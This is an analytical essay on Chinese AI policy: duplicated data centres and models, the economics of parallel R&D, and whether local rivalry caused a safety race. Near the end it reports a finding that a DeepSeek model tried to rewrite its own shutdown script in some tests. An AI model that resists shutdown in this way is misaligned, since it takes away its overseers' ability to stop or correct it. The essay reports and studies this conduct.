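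In the planned system, a data centre reports its free capacity to a shared platform. A customer specifies how much computing power and network capacity a job needs, and the platform finds a suitable centre, sends the job there and handles billing. Chen Yili of CAICT told a conference in June 2025 that customers would not need to know which chips ran their jobs. Chen's slides gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide.

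By June 2026 China had more than 70 transmission corridors between computing hubs and major regions, and the government had approved 17 regional nodes to connect them. The national platform was still connecting to provincial platforms that September. Its marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and offered over 2,000 computing products from some 200 suppliers, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reported in July that about 70% of the country's AI computing resources had joined the network.

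These figures count connections and listings, not sales. In November, Economic Daily wrote that scheduling between regions still did not really work. Long-distance connections were too slow for some immediate tasks, and performance fell sharply when operators combined different kinds of chips. The centres' many owners also lacked a trusted way to measure work and settle payments. If a Shanghai company's job runs on slower chips in the west, for example, both sides must agree on what an hour on those chips is worth.

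The network had not solved the problem of idle chips either. Economic Daily put actual use of AI computing power at 36.8%. According to Huxiu, that figure comes from CAICT data for 2025, when customers used 1.4 billion of about 3.8 billion available chip-hours.

The industry ministry's much higher rate of 71.4% for mid-2026 is a different measure, which Yicai's editorial *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026) describes as the share of rack space that holds equipment. A data centre could have full racks and still leave most of its chips idle, so the ministry's rate is weak evidence that demand has recovered.

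Better connections to the west may not help much. According to Yicai's editorial, eastern China has 55.9% of the country's AI capacity. At CAICT's rate of use, eastern data centres could in principle have done all the work that customers across China paid for, with capacity to spare. This rough calculation combines figures from different dates, but it suggests that many idle chips are too weak for the customers who are short of computing power, which better connections would not fix.

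The central government may therefore build more itself. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government was drafting a five-year plan to spend about $295 billion on a national network of AI data centres, with 80% Chinese technology.

### What provinces did afterwards

Xinhua reported in August 2026 that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all aim for "global AI competitiveness" in their plans for 2026 to 2030. These places have the most AI companies and researchers, and a country might reasonably want more than one centre of AI development, so the overlap isn't necessarily a failure of coordination.

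Some other provinces have specialised. Anhui is investing in chips, and Hubei makes equipment for optical communications, an industry already well established in its capital, Wuhan. Xiao Hongwei, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, presents this as evidence that regions are complementing one another.

There is less specialisation in data centres. Henan wants to become a "computing power hub", while Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou all offer clean energy for AI computing. Guizhou was still expanding its data centres in August 2026 despite high local debt, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026), and by then towns and counties were pursuing them too. "Local conditions" can justify nearly any of these projects, because a place may be cool, sunny, windy, close to a big city or rich in hydropower.

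By July 2026, the NDRC had extended its restrictions to tighten the approval of new large data centres as well as small ones, Huxiu reported. But the richest cities remained generous to AI companies. That month, Shanghai offered much larger compute subsidies than in 2023, and Beijing had added support for newly filed models.

Xi returned to the subject on 16 October 2026 in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. He said his greatest worry was that places would rush into new industries together and then all abandon them. He also warned against involution and blind competition, according to Newtalk's *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on Chinese state media.

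Ulanqab had signed more than 100 data-centre projects, according to China Central Television's *时政微观察* (2026). Xi told officials there to finish the next ones on schedule. Xinhua's English-language account, *Xi Focus* (2026), includes that instruction but not the warning. Ulanqab belongs to one of the ten approved clusters, so Xi could encourage building there and discourage it elsewhere without contradicting himself. But officials in other cities had seen him praise the industry and tell every region to seize its opportunities.

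He also urged officials to have a "correct view" of what counts as good performance, a slogan that doesn't define how to score them. In August 2026, 盛 and colleagues had proposed a more exact system, with a yellow warning for any area that used less than 40% of its computing power and a red one below 30%. Areas with a warning would have to stop approving new centres and would receive a smaller bond quota the next year. CAICT's figure for China as a whole is low enough for a yellow warning.

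盛 and colleagues also wanted the government to hold officials responsible for wasted money and reward those who cancelled bad projects. They hoped to change the habit of treating more projects as a greater achievement, which suggests that existing evaluations had not changed it. Neither they nor the November commentaries in Economic Daily and Yicai name any official whom the Party had punished for duplicating an AI project.

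### Can the central government call off the contest?

The case for central coordination is that no city can end the duplication by itself. A mayor who stays out of AI may lose investment and promotion to one who backs it. Private investors can let their own failing data centres close, but they cannot stop a city from building another with public money. The NDRC can refuse to approve such projects, and only a national body could easily persuade hundreds of owners to use the same system for measuring and selling compute.

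Yicai's editorial blames the duplication on incentives that governments created. Data centres bring cities tax revenue and count towards local GDP. Because the government now classifies computing power as infrastructure, city-owned companies treat it as a safe investment, like a road, although nobody yet knows which chips customers will want. The editorial argues that such an uncertain industry needs many small experiments by private companies. On this view, some duplication is useful as long as the people who choose the projects also bear the losses.

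The central government has also kept renewing its support for computing infrastructure. In April 2026 the Politburo included computing among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) reports that central guidelines again called for a national computing network that autumn. Each announcement gives local officials another chance to show that they are following central policy, even when doing so leads them to projects that suit their cities poorly.

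In the example of the two mayors, choosing AI over a local speciality raised a mayor's chance of promotion by 50 percentage points, whatever the other mayor did. Suppose the Party punished mayors who duplicated each other's projects, and a mayor considered the punishment as bad as losing a guaranteed promotion. The threat would deter duplication only if the chance of punishment were above 50%. A penalty less than half as severe would not work even if it were certain, and a talk with a market regulator is probably milder than that.

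If the penalty were strong enough, one mayor would back AI and the other would back a speciality, which is the best result for the country. But both would want to be the one backing AI, so each would rush to announce a project first. Study Times' *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), a commentary in the newspaper of the Central Party School, describes similar behaviour in the early years of the boom. Many local governments claimed land and resources to secure an "entry ticket", and bought chips without properly considering who would use them.

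The NDRC could avoid rewarding speed by approving only data centres that already had customers. Reuters's source said the NDRC wanted such a rule in 2025. Economic Daily was still recommending one in November 2026, so the rule had probably not become general practice.

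## Whether the duplicate models were a waste

In July 2024 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the hundred model war had caused "a huge waste of resources, especially computing power". Colville reports that he also said foundation models had let China catch up with the leaders, so his complaint was about the number of models. Economists have long argued that several attempts at one goal can be worth paying for even if most of them fail. How well that argument justifies the hundred model war depends on how different the attempts were and what the failures left for others to use.

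### Robin Li's charge

Li had made his case more fully in November 2023, when he compared a large language model to an operating system, which thousands of applications can share. He argued that developers therefore need only a few models, and that repeatedly building new ones wastes society's resources. He complained that companies "and even cities" were stocking up on chips and building computing centres to train models from scratch, according to Reuters' *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources*.

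He also doubted that most of these models could succeed. The South China Morning Post reported that he expected them to lack "emergent abilities", skills that appear only in models with enough parameters and training text. Most openly available Chinese models then had 6 billion to 13 billion parameters.

Many of the products did look alike. Colville points out that the chatbots of ByteDance, Baidu and iFlytek copied even the layout of ChatGPT's web page, and Fortune (2023) reported that analysts found the competing models too similar. Colville adds that many companies launched models merely to look as if they were meeting political demands. The evidence for this is one anonymous entrepreneur's remark, so it is hard to tell how common that motive was.

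Some models were also built on the same American technology. In March 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence warned Premier Li Qiang that Chinese companies relied too heavily on Meta's Llama, according to Mendoza (2024). One of those companies was 01.AI, whose model topped a ranking of open-source systems in November 2023. The model was more than a copy, because 01.AI used some of Llama's technology but trained the system on new data, according to OODA Loop's *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist*.

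*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) makes the more serious allegation that Huawei derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The researchers compared statistical patterns in the parameters that relate each token to the others. These patterns change little under further training. Their average correlation between the two models was 0.927, far higher than is usual for unrelated models. Huawei has denied the allegation, which in any case concerns a model from 2025.

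The charge that duplicate models were copies partly conflicts with the charge that they wasted computing power, because copying a model takes little computing power. Even models trained from scratch in 2023 were mostly cheap by later standards. China had about 130 models by July of that year. If each had cost 40 million yuan to train, as the final run of DeepSeek's far larger V3 did, the total would have been 5.2 billion yuan. Zhipu alone spent slightly more than that on research in 2024 and 2025 combined. The estimate omits failed experiments and staff, but it suggests that a few serious developers used most of the computing power.

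Li also had a commercial interest, because Baidu was selling access to its own model. In the same July 2024 speech, he argued that closed models like Baidu's were more efficient for business than open ones (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). Six months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivals could not easily match.

### Why several attempts can be worth paying for

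Nobody knows in advance which research project will succeed, so a country may do well to support several. As *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) puts it, "parallelism need not imply waste". In 1942, for example, the managers of the American atomic bomb project were supporting five methods of producing the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) notes that their ranking changed several times. One of the early favourites, the centrifuge, proved unworkable at the time.

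Parallel attempts are worthwhile only up to a point, as a simple calculation can show. Suppose one successful model is worth 100 to the country and a second adds nothing. Each project costs 2 and independently has a probability p = 0.05 of succeeding. With n projects, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The nth project makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the earlier ones fail. It therefore adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × 100 to the expected benefit. The first project adds 5 and the 18th adds 2.09, just over its cost. The 19th adds 1.99, so the country should stop at 18.

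Developers have a different reason to enter. Suppose one successful developer receives the whole 100, chosen by lot if several succeed. If n developers enter and each has probability p of succeeding, each expects to receive 100 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ÷ n. At a cost of 2 each, entry is worthwhile for up to 45 developers. If the government pays half of each project's cost, 99 enter.

| Projects | Who would choose this number | Chance of at least one success | Total cost | Expected net gain to the country |
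|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A planner acting for the country | 60% | 36 | 24 |
| 45 | Developers paying their own costs | 90% | 90 | About 0 |
| 99 | Developers with half their costs paid | 99% | 198 | −99 |

Most of the later entrants are competing for a market that other firms would have served without them. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, describe a similar problem in ordinary markets. A new firm counts the customers it takes from rivals as a gain, although the country gains little from the switch. Markets with high set-up costs and similar products therefore tend to attract too many firms.

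In this example, the government should charge each developer about 1.3 to enter, which would hold the number of developers at 18. A 30% subsidy, the highest rate in many Chinese voucher schemes, would bring in 69. Real vouchers had less effect because they covered only compute and usually had a cap.

However, the example assumes that the winner collects the full value of its model. Dasgupta and Maskin assume the same, but this fits Chinese AI badly because price cuts and free downloads passed much of the benefit to users. If the winner collected only half the value, just 10 developers would enter without support, which is too few. A subsidy covering a sixth of the cost would bring the number back to 18. A modest subsidy can therefore be justified if users get much of the benefit, but a subsidy doesn't have to be large to attract too many developers.

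### When the attempts are too alike

The calculation also assumes that each project succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the 18 projects follow only six methods, with three developers using each, and that developers with the same method succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success falls from 60% to 26%. The country then spends 36 for an expected benefit of about 26.

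Dasgupta and Maskin show that competition pushes rivals towards projects that are too similar, because a developer gains from beating or tying with a rival, while the country gains only when somebody succeeds where the others fail.

For example, suppose the first developer uses a familiar method with a 50% chance of success. If a second developer copied it, the two would split a prize of 100 if the method worked, so the second could expect 25. If it instead tried a different method, at the same cost but with a 30% chance of success, it could expect only 22.5, because it would still have to split the prize if both methods worked. The second developer therefore copies, which adds nothing for the country, whereas the different method would have raised the chance of at least one success from 50% to 65%.

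ChatGPT probably strengthened this pressure by showing everyone which approach worked. It also made success more likely. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a similar case, the transistor, which historians estimated perhaps 25 organisations could have built in 1947 once they knew it was possible. If a project's chance of success, p, rises from 0.05 to 0.5 in the example, the country needs only 5 projects, yet 49 developers find it worthwhile to enter, so matching ChatGPT was a poor reason to support a hundred developers.

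The argument for many attempts is stronger if the goal was to build leading models with far fewer chips than American companies had. Few people could have guessed in spring 2023 which developers would succeed. A planner choosing five developers would probably have started with Baidu and Alibaba and might well have missed DeepSeek, which was then an investment fund's new venture. But DeepSeek funded itself, so its success is a better argument for letting developers enter than for subsidising them.

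A shortage of chips is an argument for fewer attempts. Dasgupta and Maskin allow that a single project may be best when large projects are much more productive than small ones. In the example, it would be better to spend the 36 on one combined project than on 18 separate ones if the combined project had more than a 60% chance of success. This is the argument for the national team that some Chinese researchers wanted, though it also requires officials to choose the right team.

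Developers can also try methods one after another. Scherer uses an example from the economist Richard Nelson about a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that it reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
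|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one. Trying them one after the other is cheapest but slowest, so the best choice depends on the cost of a month's delay. In an earlier version of the work, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel attempts when the advance sought is large, the best approach is uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

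Developers can use small models as prototypes to test a method before paying for a large training run. They save money by dropping the weaker designs early. Private investors eventually forced some start-ups to do so, but a city that rewards every newly filed model gives developers a reason to keep working on the weaker designs.

### What other developers gain

Even a failed project may train engineers or produce methods that others can use. If each project in the original example leaves others with benefits worth 0.5, a quarter of its cost, the useful number of projects rises from 18 to 24. Those benefits would have to be worth about three-quarters of a project's cost to justify the 45th project, and 98% to justify the 99th.

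Open-weight models could produce benefits on that scale, because any number of companies can use the same model. Sixth Tone reports that most Chinese AI companies now adapt existing models, typically DeepSeek's. But one excellent open model can supply all of these companies, and mediocre models may go unused even when they are free.

Scherer points out that there is more reason to run projects together if they can learn from one another along the way, and more reason for others to wait if the lessons come only when a project has finished. A city that postponed its own model until January 2025 could have downloaded R1, though some developer still had to build a model first.

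### What happened in solar power

Solar panels are the most hopeful precedent for local overinvestment. Until the financial crisis of 2009, Chinese manufacturers grew mainly by exporting, with support from local governments, according to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. When European governments cut their solar subsidies, China's central government created a domestic market to save the industry. China now makes most of the world's solar panels.

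*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) compares cities that adopted solar subsidies with a weighted mix of others that had been on similar paths, using data from 2004 to 2020. It attributes 40% to 50% of the national changes in solar innovation, prices and revenue to these local policies. It estimates that the benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded the cost of the subsidies by 65%, or by about twice that when environmental benefits are included. Subsidies for innovation gave the best value.

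Those data end before the latest glut. *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026) reports that 22 of China's main solar manufacturers lost a combined 31.4 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and that 19 of them lost money. Longi, one of the largest, had lost money for 12 quarters in a row, and its debts had risen from 57% to 67% of its assets. Other parts of the industry did better, so across all 99 listed solar companies, profits of 36.1 billion yuan nearly offset losses of 37.1 billion.

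A solar company's loss isn't necessarily a loss for the country, since buyers benefit from cheap panels. Unpaid debts are a clearer sign of waste. The solar manufacturer LDK once provided 20,000 jobs and 12% of the tax revenue of its home city, Xinyu. When it began to default in 2012, the local government put in more money and helped persuade banks to rescue it. By 2016 LDK owed 51.6 billion yuan and had assets of 13.7 billion, according to *Lan Xiaohuan on China's Local Government Competition and Overcapacity*.

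Lan, an economist at Fudan University, still thinks local overinvestment can be useful. Farmers learned industrial work in inefficient rural factories in the 1980s and 1990s, and price wars forced home appliance manufacturers to cut costs and then improve quality. But Lan argues that these benefits depend on letting weak companies fail and on ending subsidies once they have achieved their purpose.

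Electric vehicles have followed a similar course. China makes most of the world's electric cars, but by 2025 its factories were using less than half of their capacity. The government also helped create demand. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) describes how it supports new consumer products with purchase incentives and infrastructure, while companies compete in a "tournament-like system" for state-controlled resources. An industry can therefore lead the world despite a glut, but this history doesn't show whether the benefits outweighed the cost.

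### Why AI models are different

A second AI model that does the same job as the first adds little even if demand grows, because the first can serve more customers by running on more chips. By contrast, a surplus solar factory can still become useful, because supplying twice as many customers takes twice as many panels. A model can also become obsolete in months, while a solar panel may generate electricity for decades.

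Solar manufacturers also learned to make panels more cheaply by making more of them. An AI developer learns from each training run too, but a hundred developers repeating a published method will learn much the same things. When a Chinese company gives its model away, many of the beneficiaries are abroad. The solar study counted only benefits to Chinese citizens, and a similar study of AI would have to exclude benefits to foreign users.

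AI is less risky in one respect, because model developers employ few people compared with a company like LDK, so a mayor has less reason to rescue one. But a city that has borrowed to build an AI data centre may find it harder to abandon the project.

Chinese models that duplicated foreign ones were also useful at home, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China and users there needed a domestic alternative. That justifies having several Chinese developers, to keep prices down and guard against failure, but hardly a hundred.

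### What failed projects left behind

Most developers that stopped training large models seem to have changed their business rather than closed. Of 144 companies that registered models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training in 2025, according to Economic Observer figures cited by Sixth Tone. Many of the rest could presumably use the same engineers to adapt other companies' models.

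The evidence is better on people joining start-ups than on where they went afterwards. Between the start of 2023 and July 2024, at least 25 executives left large Chinese internet companies to found AI businesses, according to Chen in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*. Meituan bought the start-up Light Years Beyond partly for its staff and released its own large model about two years later, but it is unclear how much the original team contributed. Researchers could trace such moves through engineers' career histories and the names on technical papers.

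The chips may be harder to reuse. Sixth Tone compares idle data centres to the fibre-optic cables that American companies laid in the 1990s. By some estimates, 85% to 95% of the cables went unused for years after the dot-com crash, and companies such as Google and Netflix later grew on the cheap capacity. Sixth Tone suggests that Chinese data centres could serve local start-ups or manufacturers, and one in Zhengzhou was reportedly giving away compute vouchers. But old cable can carry more data once its owner replaces the equipment at each end, whereas an AI chip from 2023 loses much of its value as faster ones appear.

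Nobody seems to have published a list of failed model developers' unpaid debts. Start-ups that raised money by selling shares usually have less debt than manufacturers, and their investors bear most of the loss. The city-owned companies that borrowed to build data centres are more likely to be in debt.

### The total public cost

No one appears to have published an estimate of what the hundred model war cost the public. Sixth Tone cites an official estimate of up to 400 billion yuan for the national "East Data, West Computing" project, but that project predates ChatGPT, covers ordinary data centres as well and includes private investment.

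The closest academic work, Chen, Liu and Song's *Decentralized Industrial Policy*, covers all industries. It estimates that local governments' subsidies through the state-owned companies they control are worth about 2.9% of GDP. In its model, these subsidies raise national welfare by 0.2 percentage points, and distributing the same money according to the national interest would double the gain.

Chen and colleagues suggest that provinces duplicate each other's industries because each gains by making what it would otherwise buy from the others, even if the country as a whole gains nothing. This explanation doesn't depend on officials seeking promotion. A city whose companies pay Hangzhou developers for AI might support a local model for the same reason.

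Known public spending on AI includes 39.5 billion yuan that governments invested in data centres between 2023 and July 2025. The voucher budgets of Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing's development area come to about 1.7 billion yuan a year, if Shanghai's covers a single year. Adding these figures would count some money twice, because a company can spend its voucher at a data centre the state has already paid for. Investments also have to be compared with their current value. The cities that bought into Zhipu, for example, had made a large paper profit by August 2026.

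The cost to the treasury can also differ greatly from the waste. Suppose a city refunds 2 million yuan to a company that would have trained its model anyway. The refund moves money from the city to the company but uses no extra compute. If the 2 million yuan is instead a 30% refund that leads a company to train a useless model, the country loses the whole 6.7 million yuan of compute, less anything that others learn from the model.

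Officials are likely to subsidize some models that customers don't need, because a city can easily check that a company has filed a model but has more trouble judging whether it is useful. Branstetter and Li argue in *The Challenges of Chinese Industrial Policy* that companies and regional governments exploit the gap between what the central government wants and what it can observe.

To estimate the waste, researchers would need to know how much each company received, how many chip-hours it used, and how many paying users it still had a year or two later. They would also need the value of cheap land, electricity and loans, and a way to identify projects that would have gone ahead without support. Shanghai already collects some of this data, since companies claiming compute subsidies must list every training task with its chips and running time. If the city published those records with the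 payments, researchers could make a first estimate for Shanghai.

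## Whether officials' rivalry produced a race without shareholders

Duplication costs money. Racing, in which developers hurry or cut precautions because of their rivals, can also make their products dangerous. The large number of Chinese models is evidence of duplication but does not show that developers raced.

Suppose ten cities each pay a local university to build a chatbot. Each university gets the same fee no matter when it finishes, and must spend six months on testing. The country ends up with ten similar chatbots, but nobody has a reason to hurry.

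Two companies can be in a race even if their products have nothing in common. Suppose one is building a program to read X-rays and the other a program to forecast floods, and an investment fund has promised 1 billion yuan to whichever launches first. Each plans six months of testing, but if one cuts this to five, the other has a reason to cut it to four.

Speed alone doesn't prove that companies are racing, since a company that adapts a downloaded model in a week may be quick only because the job is small. But duplication can lead to racing, because companies with similar products compete for the same customers and the first to release may keep them.

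### Whether a race needs shareholders

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

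A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. These values need not be money. A company might want profit, but a laboratory might want credit for a discovery and a mayor might want promotion.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and every team chooses the same safety level s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the team's chance of winning anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). With five teams and both e and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

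More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The table applies the formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. A team can make up for low capability by cutting precautions when μ is 1, but capability matters much more when μ is 6.

| What each team knows | Risk with 2 teams, μ = 1 | Risk with 5 teams, μ = 1 | Risk with 2 teams, μ = 6 | Risk with 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
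| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra teams reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Chinese developers publish test scores and often the models themselves, so the bottom row fits them best. When every team's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety level depends only on its lead over the runner-up. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2. Extra teams add danger because they make a close runner-up more likely. A city's subsidy could therefore make the leader less careful if it helps the runner-up catch up, whereas subsidising a developer far behind the leaders adds to duplication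 without speeding up the race.

In the mathematical model, the first team wins the whole prize, an assumption that fits chatbots poorly. DeepSeek released R1 more than two years after ChatGPT and still transformed the Chinese market. The mathematical model also omits the risk that a company will lose customers by releasing a bad product.

Other writers blame the pursuit of profit. In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, argued in The Economist that AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand profit incentives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their precautions, warns that competition may reward profits over safety.

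These are good reasons to expect profit-seeking companies to race, but they do not show that developers without shareholders would be careful. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons without any shareholders. The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Public or non-profit ownership should help if profit is the main cause. But if any large prize can cause a race, rivals need to trust each other more or merge their projects, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest.

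At least one researcher at DeepSeek, which began without outside investors, feels that he is in a race. Liu Shengyu writes the low-level code that helps chips run models efficiently, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. In a passage quoted in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he wrote that if he slacked off, other companies would still develop their models and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". The pressure he describes comes from other AI companies, not from shareholders or mayors.

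### From a mayor's career to a faster release

The claim that rivalry between officials caused a race depends on four steps: officials gain from AI projects, they therefore fund more developers, more developers lead to faster releases, and faster releases lead to less care. Even if each step had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim would have only a 24% chance.

Officials probably gain from AI projects. Complying with central policy has helped city leaders' careers since 2013, and Yu describes provinces and cities competing for talent and investment in the industries the central government favours. But the studies of promotion do not measure the effect of AI projects.

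Cities also gave developers money, but this did not always create new ones. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* argues that private companies drive development while local governments use money to compete for clusters of them. The number of developers does not grow when a city lures one from elsewhere or buys a stake in an established one, as several did with Zhipu. Vouchers are more likely to have added developers, mainly small companies that adapt existing models.

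It is harder to show that these extra developers made anyone release a model sooner. Baidu's launch of Ernie Bot in March 2023 is the best-documented case of haste. A week before the launch, hundreds of employees were working around the clock and the model was still in training, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Baidu Scrambles To Ready China's First ChatGPT Equivalent Ahead of Launch*. Baidu had asked other teams to lend staff and chips, and some employees said they had too little time to build a product that worked well.

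Beijing's city government did not publish its plans for compute subsidies until May, so subsidised rivals cannot explain this rush, though the prospect of Chinese rivals may still have contributed. According to Semafor, Kevin Xu, who writes a technology newsletter, argued that Baidu could benefit greatly from being the first major company in the Chinese market even if Ernie Bot was lacklustre.

Zhipu provides better evidence for the claim. In July 2025 it rushed the final month of training GLM-4.5 to match Moonshot's K2. City funds had supplied most of Zhipu's latest funding round, which closed two months earlier, so public money had helped one strong developer keep up with another. But Zhipu was hurrying to protect its position in coding, and there is no sign that a city asked it to hurry.

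The claim that more developers led to faster releases is therefore the weakest step in the argument. Vouchers mostly helped companies that posed little threat to the leading developers. Zhipu is the main exception, but it received most of its public money after the first surge had ended.

### What the subsidies rewarded

Cities that wanted a race would probably have paid more for early releases. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2023 measures include platforms for evaluating models, stronger protection of personal data, and training in research ethics, but they set no release deadline and offer no bonus for releasing a model first.

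Heide notes that Beijing also wanted independent non-profit organisations to design tests and wanted more research on "intent alignment", or getting models to do what people intend. The Politburo had called for attention to "risk prevention" in the same statement that promoted general AI.

Beijing's measures do not tie support to a model's test results. The city's help with security assessment and filing could speed up releases as well as improve the checks. Its 2026 vouchers for newly filed models come closer to rewarding speed, but a developer must pass the regulator's review before claiming one.

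### What developers did about safety

A developer can rush an announcement without exposing the public to an untested product. Baidu's rush to announce Ernie Bot led to an embarrassing presentation, but there is little evidence that it led to an unsafe public service. Baidu first released the chatbot only to selected users (Feng and Pan, 2023, *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*). Everyone else had to wait until the regulator approved it in August.

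Since then, Chinese companies have published very little about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results published by launch day.

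The companies may have tested more models without publishing the results. The count also does not separate hurried releases from slower ones, so it cannot show that haste kept companies from publishing. A company may publish nothing because neither its customers nor the regulator asks it to.

Zhipu received more public money than Alibaba's cloud company or DeepSeek but did not get a lower safety grade, which is some evidence against the idea that public money made developers careless. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, which run from 0 to 4.3, Zhipu scored 0.88, Alibaba's cloud company 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. All three got an F for risk assessment, which covers how thoroughly companies test their leading models for dangers.

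DeepSeek's score also suggests that having no outside shareholders does not make a developer careful. But three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the grades partly measure openness. Of the three, only Zhipu answered the institute's survey.

Western companies did not all do better. Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66, but the American company xAI and France's Mistral both failed. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. These changes are more direct evidence of racing than anything in the Chinese grades, and the companies that made them have private owners.

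The institute did not grade any state-run developer, but at least one, Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published detailed work on safety. Its researchers assessed some 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of about 100 pages, according to the newsletter Import AI. In the years before ChatGPT, 12 of the 26 Chinese projects that Ding and Xiao studied discussed ethics or governance. Anyone who wanted to use GLM-130B had to apply and give their background and purpose.

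Safety research also grew during the hundred model war. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced models in the six months to May 2024. But a laboratory can publish such papers and still release its model too early.

Official tests are not much help in comparing developers. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that CAICT, the ministry institute, tests models every quarter but does not disclose which company earned which score. By early 2025 the tests were also narrower than in April 2024, when they included a model's "appeal for power".

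### DeepSeek's rules and its rivals' models

Some leading developers took more visible precautions in 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it will let people download its models.

DeepSeek plans to test each model without the filters that protect its online service, because the download does not include them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that about a week earlier, Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

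The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares its model with the best open model and the leading closed ones.

| DeepSeek's model compared with its rivals | What DeepSeek must do before offering it for download |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the best open model | Follow the standard procedure |
| At least as strong as the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyse the gravest dangers, reduce the risks, test without filters, consider a phased release and get its ethics committee's approval |
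| At least as strong as the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin and get the committee's approval |

These rules could loosen as rivals advance. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a model that scores 55. DeepSeek's model would need the committee's approval. If a rival then released an open model that scored 60, DeepSeek's unchanged model would qualify for the standard procedure.

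There is a good argument for this, because a dangerous model adds less risk when people can already download a more dangerous one. But each advance by one developer can then reduce the checks on the others, even if none of them is rushing. Only the strongest open model affects the comparison, so a small subsidised developer whose model scored 30 would make no difference.

### Other reasons to hurry

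Investors clearly influenced Baidu. *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the company's shares rose almost 15% in February 2023 on news of the coming chatbot, then closed 6.4% lower on launch day. The fall wiped out about $3 billion of Baidu's value. Robin Li said the company launched an imperfect product because of market demand, by which he may have meant demand from customers rather than investors.

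Shareholders can punish carelessness as well as delay. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made a mistake in an advertisement. City leaders may face less of this pressure, because a leader who is promoted for announcing a model can leave before its faults appear.

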